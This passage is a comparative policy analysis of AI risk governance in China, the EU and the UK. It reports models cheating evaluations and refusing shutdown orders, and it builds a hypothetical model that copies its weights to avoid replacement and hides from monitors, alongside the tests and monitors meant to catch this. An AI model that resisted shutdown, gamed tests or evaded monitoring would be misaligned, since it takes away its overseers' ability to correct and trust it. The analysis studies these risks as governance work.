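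### The 2026 version and its attention to agents

In September 2026 TC260 replaced this text with a third version. Xinhua reports that the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies helped draft it, and OhmyNews counts 26 participating institutes, universities and companies. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Chinese state television that the framework is not mandatory but is a benchmark that regulators may follow. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) includes excerpts from the interview.

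TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on managing the risks of agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The appendix runs to nine pages in Chinese, almost as long as the framework's eleven-page catalogue of risks. OhmyNews reports that the catalogue now has a separate entry for agents, and compares the appendix's approach to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity and only the access it needs, a human approves its high-risk actions, and its credentials end when it goes out of service. OhmyNews also reports that the framework discusses real cases, including models that cheated in evaluations and refused orders to shut down.

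In the preface, TC260 says AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control. In 2024 the committee had treated uncontrollable AI as a future risk and listed it last in the catalogue.

The older concerns remain. OhmyNews noted that the listed risks include cognitive warfare, the loss of cultural diversity and illegal information that threatens the state's ideology, and that American documents have no equivalent. It also highlighted that the framework treats foreign export controls as a risk inherent in AI, but that entry has been there since 2024. TC260 has mostly added risks to the framework and removed few, so the catalogue is a good record of what Chinese officials have noticed but a weaker guide to what they would deal with first.

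### Competing readings of the loss-of-control language

Sheehan and Singer believe the framework reflects real thinking inside the Chinese state and that its main audience is Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers. They point out that the first version led to domestic standards, and that the second came out at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before United Nations meetings where China launched a different AI initiative. They also considered the possibility that the framework is mainly diplomacy, since TC260 published official English translations and tied the first version to a Chinese government initiative on global AI governance.

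Even so, they don't claim that loss of control has become a leading priority. They ask how the Communist Party ranks the nearly thirty risks in the second version. In their account, politically sensitive content has been the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They expect content to remain the top priority and see the newer material on weapons and loss of control as preparation for dangers that may grow. They also judge that China currently gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks.

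Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, gives the language more weight. In a commentary reported by China Daily (2025), he explained the new principle as a guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. Commentaries like his are stronger evidence of how influential scholars want officials to read the framework than of how officials do read it.

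According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) could escape control, but made this a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank doesn't speak for TC260, but its ranking shows that a Chinese institution can acknowledge loss of control as a risk and still choose to work on other risks.

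Chinese writing on AI also lacked an established definition of "loss of control", according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. The paper started from the ordinary meaning, in which something stops working as people intend or people can no longer manage it. That meaning covers a malfunctioning delivery robot. It also fits the 2024 framework's entry on self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, where "loss of control" appears alongside degraded performance and interruptions to service. Counting every use of the phrase in Chinese documents as a reference to misalignment would therefore overstate how often they discuss it.

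Officials gave the phrase a more practical meaning in 2026. In May the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents, according to The Standard. It requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for vigilance about advanced models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. This makes the sceptical reading weaker than it was in 2025, at least for agents. Wang's example of misalignment is also a cybersecurity problem, which is part of the CAC's job and in the name of TC260.

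### What the chatbot tests measure

China had binding rules for chatbots before it had the AI Safety Governance Framework. The CAC and six other government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Under these measures, a public service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the CAC. This condition already focuses on speech, since it depends on whether a service can sway the public and does not mention the model's capability.

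In February 2024, TC260 set out detailed tests for the assessment in a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in 2025 and took effect that November. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, and neither text is law. Both carry weight because a company needs an assessment for its filing, and officials expect that assessment to follow them. The figures below come from the 2024 document. Readers who plan to rely on them should check the official texts, especially the national standard, whose details may differ.

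An appendix to TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 | Calls to overthrow the state; separatism; extremism; pornography; harmful false information |
| Discriminatory content | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright; leaked trade secrets; unfair competition |
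| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health; damage to reputation; loss of privacy |
| Content unfit for specialised services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers in medicine, counselling or critical infrastructure |

The first controls apply to training data. Before a company collects data from a source, it checks a sample. If more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful, the company may not use that source, and it repeats the check after collection. TC260 took its categories of illegal and harmful material from the CAC's existing rules on online content, so the regulator's standards for posts and videos also apply to training data. This is some of the most direct evidence for the mission hypothesis in the Chinese documents. Once the training set is finished, human reviewers examine at least 4,000 items from it, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

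*Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024) also covers training data. This separate draft standard from the state market regulator (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration (SAC) appeared on TC260's website in April 2024.

The company also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions and each of the others at least 20. To test refusals, the company needs two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should decline to answer and one of questions it should answer.

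| Test | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing the others by making its chatbot refuse anything that touches on politics. The chatbot must also give acceptable answers to questions it should not refuse, including some on China's political system, history, culture and national heroes. The American evaluation of DeepSeek counted answers that repeated party narratives, a behaviour these tests may encourage.

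TC260 also addresses misuse and misalignment in the standard's general provisions, which it published seven months before the first AI Safety Governance Framework. It asks providers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for people using their models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. However, this passage includes no question bank, sample size or pass rate.

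### From test results to a public launch

Suppose that a company in Shanghai wants to launch a chatbot that helps teenagers with homework. The company and its results are invented.

Its staff check a sample from each data source and drop a web forum where 8% of the posts are illegal or harmful. They ask the model 1,000 questions from the main bank and judge 934 of the answers (93.4%) acceptable, which is above the 90% threshold. The model refuses 279 (93%) of the 300 questions it should refuse, which is too few to pass this test.

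The engineers add blocked keywords and run the test again. The model now refuses 294 of the 300 forbidden questions (98%), but it has also started refusing harmless ones. It refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer (8%), including one about the founding of the People's Republic that any history pupil might ask. The engineers loosen the filter, and in the third round the model passes all three tests, refusing 288 of the forbidden questions (96%) and 12 of the harmless ones (4%).

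The company sends its assessment, blocked keywords and test questions to the CAC's local office. Officials there review the documents and can test the chatbot themselves before the case goes to the national CAC, which publishes the names of accepted services. A filing is formally a registration, but in practice it works much like an approval. According to The Standard, companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules, then released many of them once the rules were in force.

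Those three rounds of testing would not show whether a pupil could use the chatbot to write malware, unless the company had chosen to test for that. If the chatbot could also act as an agent and browse the web by itself, the tests would provide little evidence of whether it followed instructions. The engineers focused on refusals because a failure there would have delayed the launch.

### Different risks in the two documents

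The same sorting by harm works for the 31 risks in TC260-003.

| Class | Framework of 2024 | TC260-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Content control | 4 | 8 |
| Misuse | 3 | 0 |
| Misalignment | 1 | 0 |
| Consumer harm | 7 | 18 |
| None of the four | 11 | 5 |

Without the last row, the distance between the two documents is 4/15, or about 0.27. All of it comes from misuse and misalignment, which make up four of the framework's fifteen classified risks and none of those in TC260-003. The zeros are slightly too strict, because a question about making explosives could come up under extremism or under a catch-all for other content that the law forbids, but a company can still pass without asking any questions about biological weapons.

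Consumer harm is the largest class in both documents, which seems to count against the mission hypothesis. However, this result depends heavily on how discriminatory output is classified, since it hurts the people it describes and is also illegal content. If it moves to content control in both documents, content control becomes the largest class in TC260-003, with 17 of 26 risks, and the distance rises to about 0.32. Coding by headings would have a larger effect. The appendix lists risks in training data and generated content, so all 31 risks would count as content, and the distance would be at least 0.6.

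Counting risks also doesn't show how much work companies must do on each. TC260-003 requires a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the socialist-values group, at least 100 for each kind of discrimination and no minimum for the rest. The table counts damage to someone's reputation and calls to overthrow the state as one risk each, but only the second requires at least 200 keywords. This fits Sheehan and Singer's view that political content is the main concern behind the binding rules and other concerns are secondary.

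The testing method also looks like the CAC's, since keyword lists, text samples and lists of forbidden subjects are the ordinary tools of a body that polices websites. The assessment treats even discrimination and privacy as matters of what a chatbot might say. This makes the tests easy to run on a question-and-answer service, but poorly suited to dangers from what a system does.

### Whether standards follow the frameworks

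A more charitable explanation of the gap is that China may issue frameworks first and standards later, so a risk without a test today will have one in a few years. If so, the frameworks are a better guide to future priorities than TC260-003.

Sheehan and Singer partly support this. In January 2025, four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. By October 2025, standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that the plans of early 2025 also covered frontier risks (severe dangers from the most advanced models). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* covers a standard for responding to AI emergencies and a new clause on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law.

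Labelling is an easy test of the theory, though. A label tells people that a picture or an article came from a machine, and online information is the CAC's oldest area of work. The quick progress on labelling shows that China can turn a recommendation into a requirement in about a year when the subject is familiar. It is harder to say whether the same will happen with recommendations on misuse and misalignment.

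By the autumn of 2026, China had issued a standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, which lets people trace an action to the agent that took it, OhmyNews reports. More importantly, China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. A mandatory standard would have more legal force than the recommended standard for chatbots. It is still a draft, and its value will depend on whether it includes pass marks as definite as the 95% for refusals.

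Other work from 2026 has little to do with frontier risks. TC260 (2026) published an official interpretation of its ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications (TC260-005). The stated principles are benefiting humanity, serving society and promoting sustainable development, and the aim is to clarify values and standardise how organisations use AI. The committee is adding requirements in several areas at once, including loss of control.

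The CAC is nonetheless growing more concerned. A September headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and the biological risks of AI. The mandatory standard covers agents, but no comparable standard has appeared for models that might help someone make a weapon, a danger TC260 has listed in its framework since 2024.

The theory also fails to explain content control itself. The CAC's binding measures took effect in August 2023, and TC260 wrote the tests in February 2024. Companies therefore had pass marks to meet for politically sensitive output seven months before TC260 published the first framework, its general account of AI risks.

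## The European Union: the general-purpose AI code of practice

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to assess four risks before they release their most capable models: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation. Large-scale discrimination was on the list until the third draft, when the drafters made it optional. Unlike China's chatbot tests, the code has no pass marks. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable and must justify that decision to the AI Office.

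### How the code relates to the AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Lacourt, 2024) explains that, under Article 56, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate codes of practice for general-purpose models. The code came out on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the Act's duties for model providers took effect. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), models already on the market when the duties began get a transition period.

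The code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, though following it is not conclusive evidence. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

The code has three chapters, each with its own authors. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm AKD, matches the chapters to the AI Act's articles. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* summarises the copyright duties.

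| Chapter | Who it applies to | Articles | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All providers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones | 53 | Document the model; inform authorities and the companies that build on it |
| Copyright | All providers of general-purpose models | 53 | Keep a copyright policy; respect websites' instructions to crawlers; handle complaints from rights holders |
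| Safety and security | Providers of models with systemic risk | 55 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the model from theft; report serious incidents |

Only the safety and security chapter deals with the classes of risk compared here. Whether the chapter covers a model depends on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which has three parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' wide reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

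The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The chapter's drafters assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

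### The four mandatory risks

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls the four risks "specified systemic risks". Signatories must assess all four for every covered model, even if they think one is far-fetched.

| Specified risk | Definition, shortened |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to obtain or much more damaging |
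| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

The first and third are misuse risks, and loss of control is a misalignment risk. The drafters list possible causes of loss of control, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having one's goals changed. This makes their term less ambiguous than the Chinese phrase, which can also describe a faulty delivery robot.

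Harmful manipulation is harder to classify. It fits better under misuse than content control, because the definition depends on the technique and scale of the effort, not on whether the message is false or illegal. A campaign that used a model to tailor arguments to millions of voters might meet the definition, but a chatbot that repeated one invented story about a politician would not. A coder could still reasonably choose content control, since harmful manipulation resembles the cognitive warfare in TC260's framework. If it is counted as misuse, three of the four risks are misuse, one is misalignment, and none is content control or consumer harm.

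### The procedure for all other risks

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. They start from risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter gives examples that they "will draw upon", including discrimination, loss of privacy, public mental health, threats to democratic processes and the concentration of power. The examples also include illegal, hateful and false content, as well as freedom of expression, which overly strict content filters could harm.

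A company does not have to test for every risk it lists. It first examines each risk's nature and sources, then decides whether the risk is systemic under the Act's definition. Suppose a developer finds that its new model ranks job applicants with foreign names lower than others, and adds discrimination to its list. If it then finds that much older and weaker models do the same, it could conclude in good faith that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities and is therefore not systemic. It would then have no duty under the chapter to measure or reduce the bias.

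The company must report to the AI Office how it identified these risks, so the office can check its reasoning. The public may not be able to, because signatories publish summaries of their reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The company must define measurable tiers of danger for each of the four specified risks. For any other risk that passes the test, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

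The chapter returns to fundamental rights in its rules on reporting serious incidents. A signatory must report to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that its model led to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or to serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. The limit is ten days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A company could therefore have to report a case of discrimination even though it never had to test its model for that risk.

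### Loss of control, from identification to release

Suppose a company in Lyon has trained a model that writes and runs software. The company, its tiers and its results are invented, but the steps follow the chapter.

At the identification stage, the company doesn't have to decide whether loss of control applies, because the code specifies it as a risk. The company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, such as one in which the model learns that engineers plan to replace it and copies its weights to an outside server.

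To analyse the risk, the company reads the research and past incident reports, then builds an isolated copy of its network with a weakness planted in it. It runs the model there 200 times. The evaluators also test a version with the fewest safeguards and look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming because it has recognised a test. Outside evaluators repeat the work unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. The normal version never tries to copy itself, but the version with the fewest safeguards succeeds in 6 of the 200 runs (3%) when testers push it to. The company estimates that the risk is unlikely but severe.

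To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company compares the results with three tiers it defined before the tests. At the first, the model can carry out single steps of an escape. At the second, it completes the whole sequence in more than 1% of runs, and at the third it also hides what it has done from the monitoring software. The model has reached the second tier, which the company accepts only with extra safeguards. The company also has to leave a safety margin, since the tests may have missed something.

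To mitigate the risk, the engineers add software that reads the model's written reasoning and halts suspicious runs. They also isolate the weights more strictly and limit the first release to vetted customers. They then repeat the process from risk identification onwards with the safeguards in place. If the risk is now acceptable, the company can release the model, and it gives the AI Office a report explaining why.

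The weak point is the 1% figure, because the company chose it. A competitor could choose 5% and also comply, if it could justify that figure. TC260's test for refusals, by contrast, has the same 95% mark for everyone. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, published an example of the framework in which a company sets out such tiers, with placeholders for developers to fill in.

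Earlier versions of the code would have given companies less freedom. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025), in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, wanted tiers on a fixed scale that would allow comparison between companies, where possible, and proposed numerical performance indicators. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had no indicators and, according to its introduction, none should be expected in the final text. Fixed thresholds would be hard to set for loss of control, because there is no agreed test for it. This is a fair reason for flexibility, but it means that the AI Office has to judge each company's argument instead of checking a score.

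### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The four risks are what remained of a list of six.

| Version | Risks named as systemic | Place of large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | On the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | The same, with automated AI research moved under loss of human oversight | On the main list, if illegal |
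| Third draft, March 2025 | The four of the final text | On an optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | An example to consider when looking for other risks |

The six types of risk in the first draft come from Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI code of practice*, and DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists the same six. Consumer harm made up one in six of the risks named in that draft, one in five in the second draft and none after that.

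The second draft defined the discrimination risk as model tendencies that cause illegal discrimination on a large scale. It gave automated decisions about large numbers of people as an example, and excluded deliberate misuse. Privacy was never on the main list. The second draft put it among "additional risks for consideration", together with surveillance, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Discrimination was thus the only rights risk on the main list.

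The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, reported the drafters' explanation in its critique *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The drafters accepted that the optional risks were serious, but considered them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT believed they had also read the Act's definition narrowly, so that a risk counts only if it arises from the capabilities that set the most advanced models apart.

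The chairs' statement of July 2025 supports this. They asked the Commission to declare that the systemic-risk duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". On this view, discrimination by AI is a real problem, but it arises with AI in general and so falls outside a chapter written for a handful of companies.

### The argument over fundamental rights

CDT objected that this creates two hurdles. A model must first be advanced enough to fall under the systemic-risk rules, and then each risk must also come from what makes the model advanced. CDT preferred to consider how widely such a model could spread an existing harm, since thousands of products may depend on the model. It also pointed out that the Act lists harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as risks of these models in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles.

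The drafters have the stronger argument on the narrow legal point, because the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" are in the definition itself, while a recital only helps to interpret it. But they don't seem to have applied the test consistently. They kept manipulation on the list even though weaker models can also write propaganda. If manipulation qualifies because more capable models do it more effectively, the same reasoning could apply to discrimination that gets worse as models grow.

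CDT cited research suggesting that discrimination sometimes increases with a model's capability. In that research, larger models processed African-American English better than smaller ones but could also show more prejudice against its speakers. The finding covers only one kind of bias and doesn't show that discrimination in general rises with capability, but it does make a blanket exclusion of discrimination seem hasty.

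Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines. She argued that regulators set safety standards for the engine rather than relying only on checks of each car. Marcus was defending the code as a whole, but her comparison also supports CDT's argument, because a company that buys a biased model may be unable to fix it.

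Some developers disliked the list for other reasons. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, had objected to the selected risks in its response to the first draft. Its later comments, *EU AI Act*, repeated the objection but welcomed the prospect of regular updates, which would let companies focus on more immediate concerns instead of having to predict the technology years ahead.

The final text partly addresses CDT's concerns by requiring signatories to consider discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression when they look for further risks. It keeps the test that worried CDT, however, and each company applies that test to its own model.

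### Who wrote the code

The AI Office chose independent experts with no financial interest in the outcome to chair and vice-chair four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered, respectively, assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means and reducing it through company governance. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired those three. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part in the plenary. A first consultation drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft drew another 354.

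The AI Office organised the process and gave legal advice. It also added a note to the second draft, directly above the list of risks. The office argued there that systemic risk must mean the same thing for every provider, whether or not it signs the code, so the list might ultimately belong in the office's guidelines. Officials evidently didn't think the choice of risks should be left to the experts alone.

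When the chairs finished the code, they told the Commission to expand the AI Safety unit to 100 people, change its hiring rules and create a team to follow new developments in AI. They cited Britain's AISI as an example of how to recruit.

The code is therefore weak evidence about the Commission's mission. The four risks are the Commission's in the sense that it picked the experts who wrote the code and published their work, but the emphasis on weapons and loss of control may come from the experts' own field. One of the second draft's criteria for choosing risks was recognition in major international reports, which suggests that sources outside Brussels also influenced the choice.

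The reason given for moving discrimination is harder to reconcile with the mission hypothesis. If overseers stress the risks that their parent bodies already deal with, the drafters should have given more prominence to risks covered by existing laws. Instead, they treated those laws as a reason to leave the risks out. The laws included the Digital Services Act, which DG Connect itself enforces.

### Rights and consumer harms in other laws

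The drafters justified making these risks optional by pointing to other laws, but CDT reviewed those laws and found gaps in each. The table adds the transparency rules that have applied since August 2026, as described in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

| Law | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management and checks for bias in data; for public bodies and some companies, a study of effects on rights | Flaws in the underlying model that the system's maker can't fix |
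| AI Act, transparency rules | Chatbots identify themselves; deepfakes carry labels | Harm that persists after the user knows that AI is involved |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Limits on the use of personal data | A clear general answer on which models count as containing personal data |
| Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines assess risks to rights | Developers that don't run a service with 45 million monthly EU users |
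| Digital Markets Act | Duties for dominant "gatekeeper" companies | Any assessment of risks to rights |

The Act's bans on certain practices cover a few of the worst cases, and from 2 December 2026 they extend to AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. In January 2026 the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to open an investigation into the platform X over such images made with its Grok tool. It could do this because X runs a very large platform, but it could not use that law against a developer that only sells access to a model.

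The high-risk rules matter most for discrimination, because they cover systems that make decisions about people. A package of amendments postponed most of these rules to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. When the drafters pointed to the rest of the AI Act in March 2025, they could expect the high-risk rules to apply much sooner. For now, model developers have only a narrow duty on discrimination, and the high-risk rules do not yet bind the companies that use their models.

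### Enforcement since August 2026

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent scientists supports the AI Office, with Alessandro Abate of Oxford University as lead scientific adviser.

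When enforcement began, the Commission listed the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. These were the four in the code and a fifth, threats to fundamental rights. The addition suggests that the Commission wants rights to be more prominent than the code's chairs made them, though it doesn't change what signatories have to do.

The first formal requests for information went out later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the office, so he is better placed to know the date. He also sees the process from the providers' side, and describes it as very cooperative until August.

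The office sent two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other, according to Mondaq, asked about copyright and missing information, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. Arab 48 instead links the figure of 30 to the safety questions. Mondaq's version is more plausible, because the drafters expected at most 15 companies to be covered and Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. By number of companies contacted, the office's first enforcement effort was mainly about paperwork and copyright.

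In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, some from Chinese companies, and had not named the companies that received the requests. A request does not imply that a company has broken the rules. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. That claim will remain untested until the office evaluates a model or orders a company to change one. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

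The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints. Whistleblowers can report a model developer anonymously, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. The general complaints tool is open to everyone but doesn't cover the duties of model providers, so a job applicant who suspects that an AI model marked her down for her name can't use the tool to complain that the developer ignored discrimination. If a small software firm built the hiring software, her complaint would go to a national authority, which can't apply the high-risk rules until December 2027.

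## The United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute's research agenda

In February 2025, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and excluded bias from its work. A month later, the drafters of the EU code made it optional to consider large-scale discrimination. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* followed in May. It divides the study of risk into six domains, three of which concern people misusing AI. The agenda is a plan for the institute's own researchers. Unlike the Chinese tests and the EU code, it gives developers nothing to comply with.

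### Six domains and the reasons for choosing them

When AISI chooses what to study, it considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government-backed research body is best placed to provide solutions. The second criterion resembles the EU drafters' argument that systemic risks must come from frontier capabilities. Both count against prioritising bias, because weaker models discriminate too. The third criterion probably counts against studying any harm that already has a regulator.

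The first domain is *cyber misuse*, the use of AI to support or carry out cyberattacks. By May 2025 the institute had more than 80 automated tests of the relevant skills. It also had specialists work with a model at length, because quick tests can miss what a sophisticated attacker would get out of it. Another planned study would measure how much a model adds by giving a set of tasks to two groups of people with little expertise, one with an AI model and the other with only the internet.

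*Dual-use science* covers AI that is highly capable at scientific tasks and could therefore help both legitimate researchers and people who want to cause harm. The agenda only defines this domain. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, includes an example of the work, a comparison of models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols.

To test for *criminal misuse*, researchers and government partners wrote a large set of requests for help with crime, such as advice on embezzling from a company without its auditors noticing. A language model then grades each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that the test covers only text and single questions, and measures whether a model complies. An answer graded "substantial" might still be useless to a criminal.

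*Autonomous systems* is the domain closest to misalignment. Its researchers study whether models can escape human control and whether they are inclined to try. For example, they built a benchmark of 50 tasks that splits self-replication into the smaller skills it requires, so that they can track each skill as it develops.

*Societal resilience*, which was new in 2025, covers the effects of AI's spread, including overreliance, job losses and markets that become unstable when many AI agents interact. The researchers concentrate on sectors where people may encounter AI without being able to control or consent to it. In 2026 they studied what tasks AI agents perform by examining 177,000 tools the agents use.

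The last domain, *human influence*, covers manipulation, persuasion and deception. In one study, a "detective" chats with another player and tries to work out that player's gender. The other player has been told either to be honest or to deceive. A person or a chatbot can take either role, and repeated rounds measure how well the chatbot reads people and misleads them. The team also studies one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and whether people who take a chatbot's advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. Much of this work concerns consumer harm, although the agenda doesn't use that term.

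The first three domains concern misuse, and the fourth mostly concerns misalignment. The human influence domain covers both consumer harm and misuse, while much of the societal resilience domain falls outside the four classes. None of the six domains is about content control, and the closest item is one line under societal resilience on the mass spread of AI-generated content.

Three of the agenda's domains concern misuse and one concerns misalignment. The half of the agenda devoted to solutions adds one team working on safeguards, mainly against misuse, and two working on control and alignment, which both address misalignment. With these teams included, the count is four for misuse and three for misalignment.

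The choice of domains is easier to understand from the institute's partners than from DSIT, its parent body at the time. The National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the Home Office each work with the institute on one of the first three domains.

### Work that the agenda does not describe

The institute says in the agenda's introduction that it cannot publish all its methods and objectives because its work is sensitive. In a footnote, it adds that it will not give details of its work on dual-use science. Measuring priorities by the amount of text would therefore give dual-use science almost no weight, although it is second on the list.

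The institute does not keep all of this work secret. The Trends Report includes results in chemistry and biology, and in October 2026 the institute published two posts on biological AI models. To estimate how much the institute prioritises this risk, an analyst would have to combine such publications, and would still miss whatever it shares only with the government and its allies.

Ministers gave child sexual abuse material more prominence than the agenda did. When they renamed the institute, they included this crime in the new criminal misuse team's remit and said that reports of AI-generated material had risen fourfold in a year. The agenda's one sentence on it calls it an "emerging area" that the institute is exploring. In December 2025 the institute published a post on its approach, which involves working with government and outside experts to prevent people from creating and spreading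 the images. The subject could count as misuse or as illegal content, but it's too small a part of the agenda to affect the overall balance.

### What the 2023 remit included

The institute began with a wider brief. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published under the Conservative government, set four priorities for testing models and stated that both safety and security were in scope.

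| Priority in 2023 | Examples given in 2023 | Place in the 2025 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Cybercrime; biology and chemistry; persuasion; disinformation | Mostly the three misuse domains |
| Societal impacts | Psychological effects; privacy; manipulation; bias; discrimination; effects on democracy | Psychological effects and manipulation under human influence; no listed work on bias or discrimination |
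| System safety and security | Weak safeguards; stolen model weights | The safeguards and control teams |
| Loss of control | Deceiving operators; self-replication | Autonomous systems, with the control and alignment teams |

Under the 2023 remit, the institute might also develop ways to check training data for bias and to reduce the "filter bubble" effects of personalised assistants, but the remit gave these only as examples and did not commit the institute to them.

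By 2024 the institute's published work was already narrower than its brief. Its May 2024 update on testing covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the abilities of agents, and safeguards. That August it announced a series of projects on how to argue that an advanced system is safe, with a focus on loss of control. None of the 2024 titles on its blog mentions bias, discrimination or privacy. Posts with general titles may include some work on those subjects, but it was evidently not a large part of what the institute published.

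### The change of name in February 2025

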